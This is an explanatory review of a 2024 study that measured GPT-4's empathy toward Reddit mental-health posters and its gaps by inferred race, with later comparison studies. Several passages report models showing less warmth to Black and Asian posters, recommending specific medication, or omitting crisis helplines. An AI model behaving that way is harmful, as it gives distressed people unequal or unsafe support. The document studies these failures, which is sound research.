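# Saadia Gabriel's study of empathy and racial bias in AI mental-health support

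## The study, its data and how it measured empathy

*Can AI Relate* (2024), by Gabriel, Puri and colleagues, studies how large language models respond to people who seek mental-health support from strangers online. The researchers mainly tested OpenAI's GPT-4, which, like other large language models, learned from vast quantities of text to generate more of it. They collected posts from Reddit, a site made up of user-run discussion forums, and compared GPT-4's replies with those of ordinary people to see how much empathy each expressed and whether it varied with the poster's apparent race. Two clinicians rated GPT-4's replies as warmer than the human ones and more encouraging of change. However, an automatic measure found less empathy in GPT-4's replies to posters who appeared to be Black or Asian.

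### Authors and motive

Saadia Gabriel, a computer scientist who also works on misinformation and toxic language, led the study. She did the research as a postdoc in Marzyeh Ghassemi's Healthy Machine Learning Group at MIT, according to the MIT News article *Study reveals AI chatbots can detect race*. When the paper first went online on 20 May 2024, she was a faculty fellow at New York University's (NYU) Center for Data Science. She moved to the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) that July, as she had announced on her web page, and is an assistant professor there. Her co-authors were Ghassemi, Isha Puri and Xuhai Xu of MIT, and Matteo Malgaroli of NYU's medical school. The final version appeared in November 2024 in the Findings of EMNLP, a companion volume to a large conference on language processing. Gabriel and her colleagues have put their code and data online.

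The authors justify the study by pointing to unmet need. They cite Pew Research Center polling from 2020 to 2022 in which 41% of Americans reported high levels of psychological distress, with higher rates among Hispanic (46%) and Black (42%) respondents than among White respondents (38%). Hospitals were already piloting language models for clinical notes and patient messages, and some researchers had proposed using them for therapy, but two recent failures made that use look dangerous.

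One case involved Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association promoted as it closed its telephone helpline. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) recounts how Sharon Maxwell, a consultant with a long history of an eating disorder, tried Tessa and received tips on losing weight. The association took the chatbot down on 30 May 2023. Psychologists had originally built Tessa to choose among prewritten answers, and had tested that version. Before Maxwell used it, Cass, the company that ran Tessa, had added a feature that generated new text. Cass said its contract covered the change, but the association said nobody had told it about the feature.

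The other failure involved a Belgian man in his thirties. In March 2023 The Brussels Times reported that he had become very anxious about the environment and had died by suicide after six weeks of intensive exchanges with Eliza, a chatbot that ran on the open-source language model GPT-J. The link between the chatbot and his death rests on the account of his widow, who told the newspaper La Libre that he would still be alive without those conversations.

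Neither story involved race. Gabriel and colleagues added it to their study because they had found no earlier research on whether language models give equitable mental-health support to different groups of patients. They open the paper with a disclaimer that it does not endorse using language models for psychotherapy, and they describe their aim as benchmarking systems already in use. Gabriel told MIT News that she was very sceptical at the start about how effective such chatbots could be.

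### Posts, replies and prompts

The dataset holds 12,513 posts and 70,429 peer replies from 26 subreddits (Reddit forums). Some are general (r/depression, r/anxiety, r/offmychest), some serve people in acute danger (r/SuicideWatch, r/selfharm), and three serve Black users (r/BlackMentalHealth, r/blackladies, r/blackmen). The researchers chose Reddit so that others could reproduce the work, which confidential therapy records would not allow. Peer replies come from untrained strangers, so scoring higher than those replies does not show that a model would outscore a therapist.

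For the model's side, the authors used the version of GPT-4 labelled gpt-4-0613, with OpenAI's default settings, and generated every reply by 15 February 2024. That version is long superseded. They ran two other models for comparison: GPT-3.5, its predecessor, and Mental-LLaMa, a much smaller model whose training included mental-health text. They gave GPT-4 its instructions in five forms:

- The social-media prompt asked for help in the style of a social media post.
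- The forum prompt asked for the style of a mental-health forum.
- The clinician prompt asked for the style of a mental-health clinician.
- The blind prompt kept the forum style and told the model not to use the poster's race, gender or age.
- The aware prompt kept the forum style and told the model to use them.

The authors tried the blind and aware prompts as remedies for bias. The social-media prompt told GPT-4 not to say it was unable to provide the help the person needed. Without that instruction, a chatbot might decline to answer some of these posts, so the replies show how GPT-4 wrote when steered away from refusing. Each reply is a single message to a single post, and the person had no chance to respond.

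### Scoring empathy

Gabriel and colleagues measured empathy with EPITOME, a scheme that Sharma, Miner and colleagues developed with clinical psychologists and presented in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (2020). EPITOME adapts older rating scales for face-to-face therapy to short written exchanges. It scores a reply from 0 (none) to 2 (strong) on each of three dimensions. Emotional reactions express warmth or concern, interpretations convey an understanding of what the person feels or has been through, and explorations ask about feelings or experiences that the post left out.

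Suppose someone writes that they have missed out on a promotion again and cannot stop crying, and a stranger answers, "I feel so sad reading this. I get how you feel. Try asking your manager for feedback." The stranger names an emotion they feel, so the reply scores 2 for emotional reaction. They claim to understand but give no detail, so it scores 1 for interpretation. They don't ask about the person's experience, so it scores 0 for exploration. Overall empathy is the average of the three scores, which is 1. The table shows wording that would earn each score.

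| Dimension | 0 (none) | 1 (weak) | 2 (strong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction | "Ask your manager for feedback." | "It'll get better." | "I feel so sad reading this." |
| Interpretation | "Ask your manager for feedback." | "I get how you feel." | "Losing out twice must be humiliating." |
| Exploration | "Ask your manager for feedback." | "What happened?" | "Are you scared you'll never move up?" |

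The advice about the manager adds nothing to any score in the table. Under EPITOME, a reply that only advises or only informs scores 0, the same as an abusive one, however useful the advice. Typical scores are also low. When Sharma and colleagues applied their own model to 235,000 exchanges on TalkLife, a peer-support network, the three scores summed to an average of 1.09 out of 6, which is an overall empathy score of about 0.36. EPITOME measures only the empathy a text expresses, not the empathy its recipient perceives, partly because asking distressed people to rate the replies they receive carries ethical risks.

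Gabriel and colleagues had tens of thousands of replies, too many to score by hand, so they trained three classifiers, one for each dimension of empathy. Each is a version of RoBERTa, a small language model that researchers often adapt to sort text into categories. They trained the classifiers on the freely shareable part of the EPITOME data, 3,081 pairs of Reddit posts and replies that trained crowd workers had scored by hand.

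The authors held back a random tenth of the data to test the classifiers. The classifiers distinguished some empathy from none with a macro F1 of 80.5% for emotional reactions, 87.3% for interpretations and 92.7% for explorations. F1 combines two rates: the share of replies assigned to a category that belong there, and the share of replies belonging to that category that the classifier finds. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores across categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones.

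Those figures are good for a yes-or-no question, but the study reports averages on the full scale from 0 to 2, which also depend on telling weak from strong. That distinction is harder to make, and the best model that Sharma and colleagues built reached only 74.5%, 62.6% and 72.6% on the Reddit data when it had to tell all three levels apart. The training data also had few strong emotional reactions, only 148 in 3,081 replies. A difference of a tenth of a point between two groups of posters can therefore depend on the distinction for which the classifiers have the least support.

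Such classifiers may also give high scores to empathetic phrasing whether or not it fits the person. An interpretation is supposed to show understanding of a particular post, so its score should depend on that post. Yet when Sharma and colleagues removed the post from their model's input and left only the reply, the score for interpretations on Reddit barely moved, from 62.6% to 62.4%, while the score for explorations fell by eight points. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Lee and colleagues that similarly found that models of empathy tend to ignore the words of the person seeking support. Sharma and colleagues also found that their model sometimes missed a brief expression of sympathy when the rest of the reply consisted of instructions, which matters here because GPT-4 often wrote like an adviser.

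### The change talk score

Empathy is only part of good support, so the authors added a measure from motivational interviewing, a style of counselling in which the clinician draws out a person's own reasons for changing. "Change talk" is what a person says in favour of a change, such as drinking less or starting treatment. *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* (Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2015) defines a scale from 1 to 5 for how well a clinician encourages change talk. Raters start from 3 and move up or down. A clinician who supplies the reasons for change instead of eliciting them scores 1, while a score of 5 requires a marked and consistent effort to deepen the client's own case for changing.

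Moyers and colleagues designed the scale for recorded sessions. They recommend rating a 20-minute segment, tell raters in advance what change the session is meant to encourage, and caution that the method may not suit sessions without such a goal. Gabriel and colleagues applied it to a single written reply to a single post, where the person posting may have named no goal and cannot respond. A high score in their study therefore means that a reply reads as encouraging, not that the person went on to talk about change, which is the technique's purpose.

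The two instruments also define empathy differently. The manual has its own empathy scale, which the study did not use. For that scale, Moyers and colleagues instruct raters to distinguish empathy from warmth and sympathy and to judge only the effort to understand the client's perspective. In EPITOME, warmth is one of the three dimensions. A reply that shows strong concern but little understanding would score low on the manual's scale but could still get a third of the available points under EPITOME.

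### Demographic parity

For fairness the authors adopted demographic parity, in the form that Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, give it:

P(Ŷ | A = 0) = P(Ŷ | A = 1)

A is a person's group, and Ŷ is the system's output, here the empathy score of a reply. The equation requires both groups to have the same distribution of scores, and it extends to any number of groups. Gabriel and colleagues tested only whether average scores differed, using a t-test, which gauges whether a gap between two averages is larger than chance would readily produce. This test would miss a case where two groups have the same average but one gets a mixture of very warm and very cold replies.

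Parity also doesn't account for what people wrote. If members of one group ask practical questions more often, they will get more advice and lower EPITOME scores, even if the responder treats identical posts the same way. Kusner and colleagues also describe a stricter standard, counterfactual fairness, which requires that the output for a person be the same as if that person had belonged to another group. The study's experiment with altered posts comes closer to this standard, while its audit of real posts relies on parity alone. Kusner and colleagues also discuss "fairness through unawareness", which means leaving protected attributes such as race out of the decision. Other details can still carry the same information, and this objection also applies to the blind prompt.

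### How GPT-4 inferred race, age and gender

Reddit users rarely state their race, so Gabriel and colleagues first tried to group posts by dialect. They used a statistical model of African-American English that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) had built from Twitter messages in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*. The model labelled each post as White-, Black-, Hispanic- or Asian-aligned. In r/BlackMentalHealth, it labelled 480 posts White-aligned and 7 Black-aligned. It labelled no posts in r/blackladies or r/blackmen as Black-aligned. Across the whole dataset it labelled 80 posts Black-aligned, and 24 of them came from r/sad, a forum with no connection to race.

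Some people who post in r/BlackMentalHealth may not be Black, but a forum with that name is very unlikely to be 96% White. Blodgett and colleagues had themselves pointed out that many African-Americans do not speak the dialect and that some of its speakers are not African-American. A model that infers race from dialect cannot identify Black users who write in standard English.

The authors instead gave GPT-4 each post and asked it to predict the writer's ethnicity, age and gender and explain the prediction, or to answer "no prediction". The prompt included two sample answers. One used an explicit demographic cue, a writer who calls herself a teenage Asian woman. The other used an implicit cue, a mention of knotless braids, from which GPT-4 had earlier concluded that the writer was Black. This method draws on content as well as dialect, so it can pick up a remark about hair or family in a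 post written in standard English.

Inferred race in the study is therefore GPT-4's guess, which may differ from how the poster identifies. Gabriel and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a stranger answering a semi-anonymous post has only such impressions to go on, and that race is partly a matter of how others perceive a person. The argument suits a study of bias in responders, but GPT-4 guessed race in response to a separate prompt, which does not alone establish that it made the same guess while writing a reply.

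In the May 2024 version, the authors justified the method in a footnote by citing GPT-4's "high accuracy" and reported no check of its guesses. The footnote doesn't show how often GPT-4 relied on real clues rather than stereotypes. Some of the posts that the study counts as Black or Asian may therefore contain no sign of race that a human reader would have seen.

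## How two clinicians rated GPT-4 against human replies

Before testing GPT-4 for bias, Gabriel and colleagues assessed the quality of its replies. Two licensed clinical psychologists scored a small sample of GPT-4 and human replies without knowing which were which. Both specialise in depression, anxiety disorders and cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured treatment that aims to change unhelpful thoughts and habits.

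### The blinded ratings

The researchers picked 50 Reddit posts at random and paired each with one reply, either from a Reddit user or from GPT-4. They masked details that identified the poster's demographic group. They told the clinicians that an AI model had written some of the replies, but not which ones. GPT-4 received the forum prompt with an added instruction to be "short" or to use "no more than 3 lines", so its replies could not score well just by being long.

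GPT-4 wrote 28 of the 50 replies (56%), and Reddit users wrote the other 22. No post had both kinds of reply, so the clinicians never compared two answers to the same person. Some posts may draw more sympathy than others, and with only 50 posts, such differences may not have evened out between the two groups. The averages are also sensitive to single ratings. Changing a clinician's rating of one human reply from 0 to 2 would have raised the human average on that dimension by 0.09.

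The clinicians scored the replies on the three EPITOME dimensions and on change talk. The table shows their average scores, with overall empathy calculated from the three rows above it.

| Measure | Clinician 1, human | Clinician 1, GPT-4 | Clinician 2, human | Clinician 2, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction (0–2) | 0.23 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 1.11 |
| Interpretation (0–2) | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
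| Exploration (0–2) | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Overall empathy (0–2) | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Change talk (1–5) | 2.08 | 3.08 | 2.31 | 3.13 |

GPT-4's lead in empathy came mostly from warmth. Both clinicians scored its emotional reactions about 0.6 of a point higher than those of Reddit users. Its lead in exploration was smaller, and neither GPT-4 nor the Reddit users asked many questions. The second clinician gave the 22 human replies an average of 0.05 for exploration, or one point in total.

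The first clinician rated Reddit users above GPT-4 at conveying understanding, and the second scored the two about equally. Gabriel and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have lost points because it has no life experience to relate to the poster's. This is plausible because, under the scoring rules, a reply can earn a 2 for interpretation by describing a similar experience, such as the writer's own anxiety attacks.

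### Where the 48% figure comes from

Gabriel and colleagues write in their introduction that GPT-4's replies were "48% better at encouraging positive behavior change in patients" than human peer support. This widely quoted figure matches only the first clinician's change talk scores, which were 3.08 for GPT-4 and 2.08 for human peer support. The second clinician's scores give about 35%, and pooling both sets gives about 41%.

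Percentages are also a poor way to compare scores on a scale that starts at 1. If the five-point scale ran from 0 to 4 instead, the first clinician's averages would be 1.08 and 2.08, and GPT-4 would look 93% better. The gap itself is about 0.9 of a point. GPT-4's average was close to 3, the raters' starting point, so the clinicians found its replies middling and the Reddit replies weak.

The change talk averages also appear to cover fewer than 50 replies. Twenty-two whole-number ratings cannot average 2.08 or 2.31, but 13 can. The clinicians may have left this question blank for some posts, perhaps because the poster was not considering a change.

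The words "in patients" also go further than the measurement, since the score rates only the reply, as the authors acknowledge in a footnote.

### Disagreement, directness and guesses about authorship

The two clinicians often gave the same reply different empathy scores. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between raters on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from 0.25 to 0.42. But both clinicians rated GPT-4's replies higher than the human ones on emotional reaction, exploration and change talk, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

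More raters might not have settled the matter. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used a shared scoring guide to rate 360 replies from GPT-5 and three other models. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the common minimum of 0.40. They disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm. In interviews, they expressed different views of good care. Some put safety first, while others gave more weight to keeping the person engaged or to cultural context. An average of two clinicians' scores may likewise combine two different ideas of a good reply.

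One of Gabriel's clinicians said GPT-4's replies seemed too direct. The authors reviewed the replies and found that GPT-4 often acted as an adviser and urged people to seek professional help, which some clinicians might see as "talking down". They link the complaint to partnership, the motivational interviewing principle that counsellor and client work as equals. Partnership has its own rating scale, but the authors report no scores on it, so the size of the problem is unknown.

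After rating the replies, each clinician estimated what share of them AI had written. The first guessed 60% and the second 35%; the true share was 56%. Gabriel and colleagues conclude that the first clinician could tell AI replies from human ones and that language models can deceive trained clinicians. The guesses are weak evidence for either claim, because a rater could guess the overall share correctly while mislabelling many individual replies, and a wrong guess doesn't show which replies the rater misjudged.

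Asking about each reply separately gives a better test. In *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, Lamm, Herbener and colleagues (2026) did this with 54 clinicians, who did well above chance, correctly identifying 79% of the human replies and 63% of the AI ones. In *When ELIZA meets therapists*, a 2025 study of replies to couple-therapy scenarios, 830 participants could rarely tell ChatGPT's replies from those of therapists.

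### Comparisons with trained therapists

Reddit replies are a reasonable benchmark for what a person posting there would otherwise receive, but they are a weak stand-in for therapy. A commenter has no duty to the poster and may intend only a line of sympathy. A therapist may hold back reassurance or advice to hear more first, which makes sense only if the conversation continues. A single reply cannot show whether a model would remember what the person said last week, notice that they were getting worse or challenge them when they needed it. Gabriel and colleagues write that a better evaluation would measure patients' outcomes.

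Later studies compared AI replies with those of therapists instead of Reddit users. The largest is *CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Southern California. The researchers took 100 questions from CounselChat, a public site where licensed therapists answer anonymous questions, and used the top-voted answer to each. Three models answered the same questions. One was gpt-4-0613, the version Gabriel had tested. The researchers recruited 100 mental-health professionals and had five of them rate each answer. The raters did not know the source of any answer or that AI had written some of them.

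GPT-4 averaged 3.37 out of 5 for empathy and 3.28 for overall quality, compared with 2.72 and 2.60 for the therapists. For empathy, Meta's Llama 3.3 scored much higher than both, at 4.22, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored only slightly higher than the therapists, at 2.76. These results support Gabriel's finding, and they come from far more raters and a design in which every source answered every question. However, answers on a public forum are informal, and the people who wrote them were not treating those who asked.

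Kamber, Brogna and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Companion*, took transcripts of real face-to-face therapy sessions in German and had GPT-5.2, running inside a purpose-built therapy system, respond to the same client statements as the therapists. Eleven professionals, ten of them licensed, compared the responses blind. GPT-5.2 averaged 5.30 out of 7 overall, against 3.52 for the therapists, and 5.23 against 3.49 on a scale that covers warmth and empathy. The widest gap was in collaboration, at 5.41 against 3.28. The complaint that GPT-4 was too direct may therefore not apply to a newer model instructed to involve the client.

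But Kamber and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably favoured longer and more structured responses. In the full set of excerpts they drew from, the therapists averaged 30 words per response and GPT-5.2 averaged 84. Using transcripts also put the therapists at a disadvantage, because in a room they can show concern with a nod or a few words, which convey less in writing.

The gap almost disappeared when psychologists wrote under the same conditions as the model. In the experiment by Lamm and colleagues, four psychologists and Llama 3.1 answered the same five fictitious patient messages, with the same treatment summary and target length. The 54 clinicians rated the model's replies 4.00 out of 5 for overall quality and the psychologists' replies 3.96. The model scored slightly higher for empathy, 4.31 against 4.08, though some clinicians commented that its replies were generic and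 at times too empathetic. The experiment used only five messages, and a stronger model might have done better, since Llama 3.1 was an older model that the researchers had compressed to run on their own computers. Still, the result suggests that part of the models' advantage in other studies comes from comparing their finished text with what people wrote or said for another purpose.

The pattern extends beyond mental health. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, a 2025 review, pooled 13 studies of ChatGPT running GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and found that it had an advantage in empathy over human professionals equivalent to about two points on a ten-point scale. The raters judged only text and were standing in for the patients.

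In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025) showed 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists answers from CounselChat and three chatbots. Both groups rated the chatbots' answers as clearer, more supportive and more respectful, but 74% of the participants said they would prefer a human therapist if they needed support.

### Where experts still find the models unsafe

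The professionals in the USC project also flagged answers that gave medical advice only a licensed practitioner should give. They flagged 7% of GPT-4's answers, 14% of Llama's and 17% of the therapists', although the therapists were licensed. But GPT-4 also declined to answer about a third of the questions and referred the person to a professional. Ruishan Liu, one of the researchers, told USC's news service that high ratings did not necessarily mean low safety risks (Raffio, 2026, *Can AI be your therapist?*).

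To probe those risks, ten of the professionals wrote 120 questions, with 20 designed to provoke each of six kinds of failure. Five other practitioners then judged nine models' answers. The table compares GPT-4 with GPT-5, a later model from the same company.

| Failure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends specific medication | 0% | 47% |
| Suggests specific therapy techniques | 20% | 85% |
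| Speculates about symptoms | 45% | 60% |
| Is judgmental | 25% | 5% |
| Is apathetic | 20% | 15% |
| Makes unsupported assumptions | 35% | 15% |

GPT-5 was less judgmental and made fewer assumptions, but it was much more likely to act as a clinician. Recommending a drug to a stranger is more serious than naming a therapy technique, which may often be harmless. With 20 questions per failure, only the large differences deserve much weight.

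Language models show a different weakness in crises. For *Evaluating the clinical safety of large language models*, Santos, Shah and colleagues (2026) sent six models short messages that would require a US therapist to stop and assess the danger. ChatGPT, running GPT-4.1, expressed empathy in every reply but never invited anyone to say more, and it ranked second to last for overall safety. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 ranked first, with a score of 0.88 out of 1. In reply to a message about intending to "finally end the pain", ChatGPT expressed sympathy and urged the person to talk to someone, but gave no helpline number.

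Newer models do better over longer conversations, though not evenly. In *K-Bench*, Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026) tested 33 models in 125 configurations, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Each held 200 conversations of up to 20 turns with simulated patients, most of whom faced a danger such as suicide, self-harm or domestic violence. An AI judge scored the transcripts. AI judges can be lenient, and those Li and colleagues tried missed most of the safety problems experts had flagged. Vowels and colleagues therefore compared their judge's ratings with clinicians' consensus ratings of 151 transcripts, and 94.2% of the ratings matched.

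Almost every model scored near the maximum for supportive conversation. The models differed most in risk exploration, which means asking questions to establish how much danger a person is in. Risk exploration scores averaged 79.9 out of 100 but ranged from 22.1 to 93.1, so only some of the models would reliably ask a person in danger what a clinician needs to know.

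## Whether GPT-4's empathy differed by race

Gabriel and colleagues looked for racial bias in two ways and got different results. In an experiment, they added demographic cues to otherwise identical posts, and GPT-4's empathy barely changed. In an audit of GPT-4's replies to real posts, they found less empathy toward posters inferred to be Black or Asian.

### The experiment with altered posts

The researchers began with 11 Reddit posts from which GPT-4 could not guess the writer's race, age or gender. They rewrote each post to suggest a Black woman, a Black man, a White woman or a White man, once with an explicit cue and once with an implicit one. For a Black woman, the explicit cue was "I am a 32yo Black woman", and the implicit one mentioned her natural hair. The wording came from phrases GPT-4 had earlier listed as signs of a group.

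Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, were paid 25 cents per reply to answer the posts as if writing to a friend. They had to list keywords from each post to show they had read it. The researchers collected up to ten replies per post and threw out any that were generic or copied. GPT-4 answered the same posts with the forum prompt, and the empathy classifiers scored both sets of replies. The table shows overall empathy on a scale from 0 to 2.

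| Apparent poster | Cue | Crowd workers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered posts | None | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Black woman | Implicit | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Black woman | Explicit | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Black man | Implicit | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Black man | Explicit | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| White woman | Implicit | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| White woman | Explicit | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| White man | Implicit | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| White man | Explicit | 0.39 | 0.49 |

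GPT-4's scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.55, while the crowd workers' ranged from 0.34 to 0.54. GPT-4 was slightly more empathetic to Black men than to White men. Its widest racial gap appeared with explicit cues, when Black women received about 15% less empathy than White women. That gap disappeared when the cues were implicit.

The crowd workers showed a clearer racial difference than GPT-4, mostly in warmth. Averaged over the four versions for each race, their emotional reaction score was about 0.70 for Black posters and 0.88 for White posters. GPT-4's scores were 1.34 and 1.36. The crowd workers also tended to show more empathy when a cue was implicit, except towards Black women.

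The experiment could have missed a small bias in GPT-4. Gabriel's team calculated that they needed at least 64 samples to detect a moderate difference, and detecting a smaller one would have required more. Replies to the same post also tend to resemble each other, so a hundred replies to 11 posts provide less information than a hundred replies to a hundred posts. The experiment included no Asian posters, so it could not test what the audit found about them.

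### The audit of real posts

For the audit, Gabriel and colleagues grouped 878 real posts by the race GPT-4 had inferred for each poster: 253 Black, 58 Asian, 47 White and 520 unknown. GPT-4's replies showed 2% to 15% less empathy to Black posters, and 5% to 17% less to Asian posters, than to White or unknown-race posters. The ranges appear to cover different prompts and measures.

The authors describe these differences as statistically significant at p < 0.05 but do not give exact p-values. At that threshold, a gap at least as large would arise less than one time in 20 if the groups' true averages were equal. Black posters received significantly less empathy than unknown-race posters from almost every combination of model and prompt.

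The paper's abstract summarises the results differently. It gives a range of 2% to 13% for Black posters and describes replies to them as consistently less empathetic than those to any other group. The range may differ because the abstract compares Black posters only with the unknown-race group. But the claim that replies to Black posters were the least empathetic does not fit the paper's figures, in which the gap for Asian posters is larger at both ends of the range.

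Reddit users' replies showed a similar pattern, with average empathy of 0.447 for Black posters and 0.439 for Asian posters, against 0.503 for both White posters and those of unknown race. The difference for Black posters was significant at the same threshold. The gaps are 11% and 13% in relative terms, well within the ranges for GPT-4. Gabriel's team concludes that GPT-4 can "reflect and amplify" the biases of peer support, but these figures are better evidence that it reflects them than that it amplifies them.

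The gaps are also small in absolute terms. A difference of 0.056 between Black and White posters is equivalent to about one reply in six losing one point on one of the three empathy dimensions. The authors call the effect in human replies small.

Gabriel's team found no significant differences by age or gender, but this is weak evidence that none existed. With the forum prompt, GPT-4 averaged 0.49 for posters under 25 and 0.44 for older ones. That gap of about 10% is as large as some of the racial gaps. The paper does not give the sizes of these groups, but all the averages for the older posters are consistent with a group of nine posts, so that group may have been very small.

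GPT-3.5, the older model, scored higher for overall empathy than GPT-4 in the same settings. The authors take this as a sign that general progress in language models does not automatically improve mental-health support. Two models from one company are too few to establish a trend, but the result shows that a more capable model can score lower on empathy.

### Why the two designs disagree

Marzyeh Ghassemi, the senior author, told MIT News that the models reacted less than people did to demographic cues but still did not respond equitably across inferred groups. Both statements can be true because they rest on different comparisons. The experiment changes only the demographic cue in a post, so any difference must come from the cue. The audit compares different posts by different people, and the groups may differ in what they write about as well as in race.

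Posts by writers inferred to be Black received 17.27 replies on average, compared with 5.64 for White writers, 4.45 for Asian writers and 7.16 for those of unknown race. The threefold difference between Black and White writers suggests that many of the Black writers' posts came from different forums or dealt with different subjects. The full dataset includes 689 posts from the three subreddits for Black users, which would have given GPT-4 many clues to race. One of them, r/blackladies, is a general community whose members also write about subjects other than distress.

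The post about knotless braids illustrates the problem, because GPT-4's output also mentioned its "underlying humor". A light-hearted post about hair calls for less sympathy than a post about despair, whatever the writer's race.

The paper does not break down the audited posts by subreddit or topic. Comparing Black and unknown-race posters within the same subreddit, or matching posts by subject and severity, would show how much of the gap remains.

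Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, give the best evidence that topic can matter in this way. They added questions about salary, health, benefits, law or politics to the end of more than 34,000 real conversations between people and chatbots, and recorded how three models answered. Differences between demographic groups were often statistically significant but tiny. Where recommended salaries differed significantly, the largest gap between groups averaged $342, while individual conversations could differ by up to $20,000. A conversation's topic predicted the answers better than the user's demographics did.

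People living in Europe and the Americas also talked about pets more often, and conversations about pets made the models more likely to recommend seeing a doctor. When Neplenbroek and colleagues added topic to their statistical analysis, the influence of demographic features fell by about 15%, so topic accounted for some of the group differences but far from all of them. Their study concerned advice with short, fixed answers, and the share could be different for supportive replies.

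Their work also bears on whether models guess a user's race during an ordinary exchange. They asked Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, to infer users' characteristics from a conversation, and for ethnicity it did worse than always guessing the most common group. Gabriel's posts may have contained clearer clues, since GPT-4 could answer "no prediction" and did so for many of them.

Gabriel and colleagues defend their use of inferred race on the grounds that a responder has only impressions to go on. The objection about topic remains, because a responder who reacted only to a post's topic, not race, could produce the same gap.

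A stronger defence is that the gap matters even if topic causes it, because Black posters still get less warmth on average. Neplenbroek and colleagues make a similar point about advice, arguing that an indirect disparity still changes what people are told and is harder to detect. Whether the gap is unfair depends on what the posters needed. Less sympathy could harm someone writing about racism at work, but not someone joking about braids.

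Another possible explanation is that the added cues made GPT-4 more cautious. Developers train models to be careful around race, so stating a person's race explicitly might suppress a bias that subtler signals would reveal. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked models to complete sentences from Wikipedia and found that the form of a cue can matter a great deal. Google's Gemma 3 was 7.5 percentage points more likely to fail to complete the sentence when the user claimed to be Black than when the user claimed to be White. When the prompt instead used features of African-American English, the gap almost disappeared.

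In that case, the explicit statement produced the disparity instead of hiding it. Gabriel's experiment also included implicit cues, and GPT-4 showed no consistent racial difference with those either. Differences in content therefore explain the disagreement better than caution about race does. However, the experiment used only 11 posts, so it cannot rule out a small effect of race itself.

### How far the scores can be trusted

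The audit had only 47 White and 58 Asian posters, so a few unusual posts could noticeably change either group's average. The comparison between 253 Black posters and 520 posters of unknown race is more reliable. However, the unknown-race posts are those that gave GPT-4 few clues about the writer's race, so they aren't a random sample of all posts and may differ from the rest in length, detail or subject.

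The number of tests is another concern. For GPT-4 alone, the paper shows three measures for each of five prompts and compares two minority groups with two reference groups, which makes 60 comparisons. If no real differences existed, about three would still fall below p = 0.05 by chance. Gabriel and her coauthors used standard t-tests and mention no correction for multiple comparisons. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since the differences for Black posters are nearly all in the same direction, but the tests reuse the same posts and so are not independent evidence.

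In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave 24 configurations of 17 models the same medical cases, changing only the patient's race and sex, either stated outright or suggested with a name. About 69 of their 1,386 comparisons would be expected to pass the usual significance threshold by chance, and none remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Pain treatment is a different task from emotional support, so this result does not overturn Gabriel's, but it shows why uncorrected differences need caution.

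A more basic problem is that the classifiers seem to have scored GPT-4 much lower on interpretation than the two clinicians did. For the unaltered posts in the experiment, GPT-4 scored 1.39 for emotional reaction, 0.12 for exploration and 0.53 overall. If the overall score is the plain average of the three dimensions, its interpretation score must have been only about 0.08. The same calculation gives between 0.06 and 0.19 for the altered posts, and about zero for the audited posts grouped by age and gender. The clinicians gave GPT-4's replies 0.75 and 0.93 for interpretation.

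The clinicians read different posts and shorter replies, which may explain part of the discrepancy. But a score near zero would mean GPT-4 almost never conveyed any understanding of what a person was going through. The clinicians plainly thought it did, so the classifiers probably missed much of that understanding.

Because GPT-4's interpretation and exploration scores are both near zero, its overall empathy score is little more than its emotional reaction score divided by three. A racial gap in overall empathy is therefore mainly a gap in expressed warmth. The study found no significant racial variation in GPT-4's interpretation scores, but scores that low leave almost no room for any.

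A classifier error could create a racial gap only if it affected some groups more than others. Suppose GPT-4 answered a Black poster's account of discrimination with fewer general expressions of sympathy and more specific understanding. The classifiers would detect the loss of warmth but not the gain in understanding. Clinicians could check for this by scoring a sample of replies to each group without knowing the posters' race, but the clinicians in this study rated too few replies to make that comparison.

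The authors acknowledge that experts disagree about how to judge the quality of therapy, and that their framework may overlook important aspects of care because of systemic inequality. They also note that they examined only a few kinds of bias and left out others, such as religious bias. They do not list differences in topic as a limitation.

### Later tests of identity and support

*CompAIssionate Other* (Goel, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest later study to Gabriel's experiment and is much larger. The researchers put a sentence such as "I'm Black" or "I'm an immigrant" before each of 1,307 social media posts about distress, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. These sentences covered nine marginalised identities, four majority identities and two neutral descriptions ("student" and "teacher"), and each post also had a version with no disclosure. Six models, including GPT-4o-mini and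 Gemini 3.8 Flash, answered every version.

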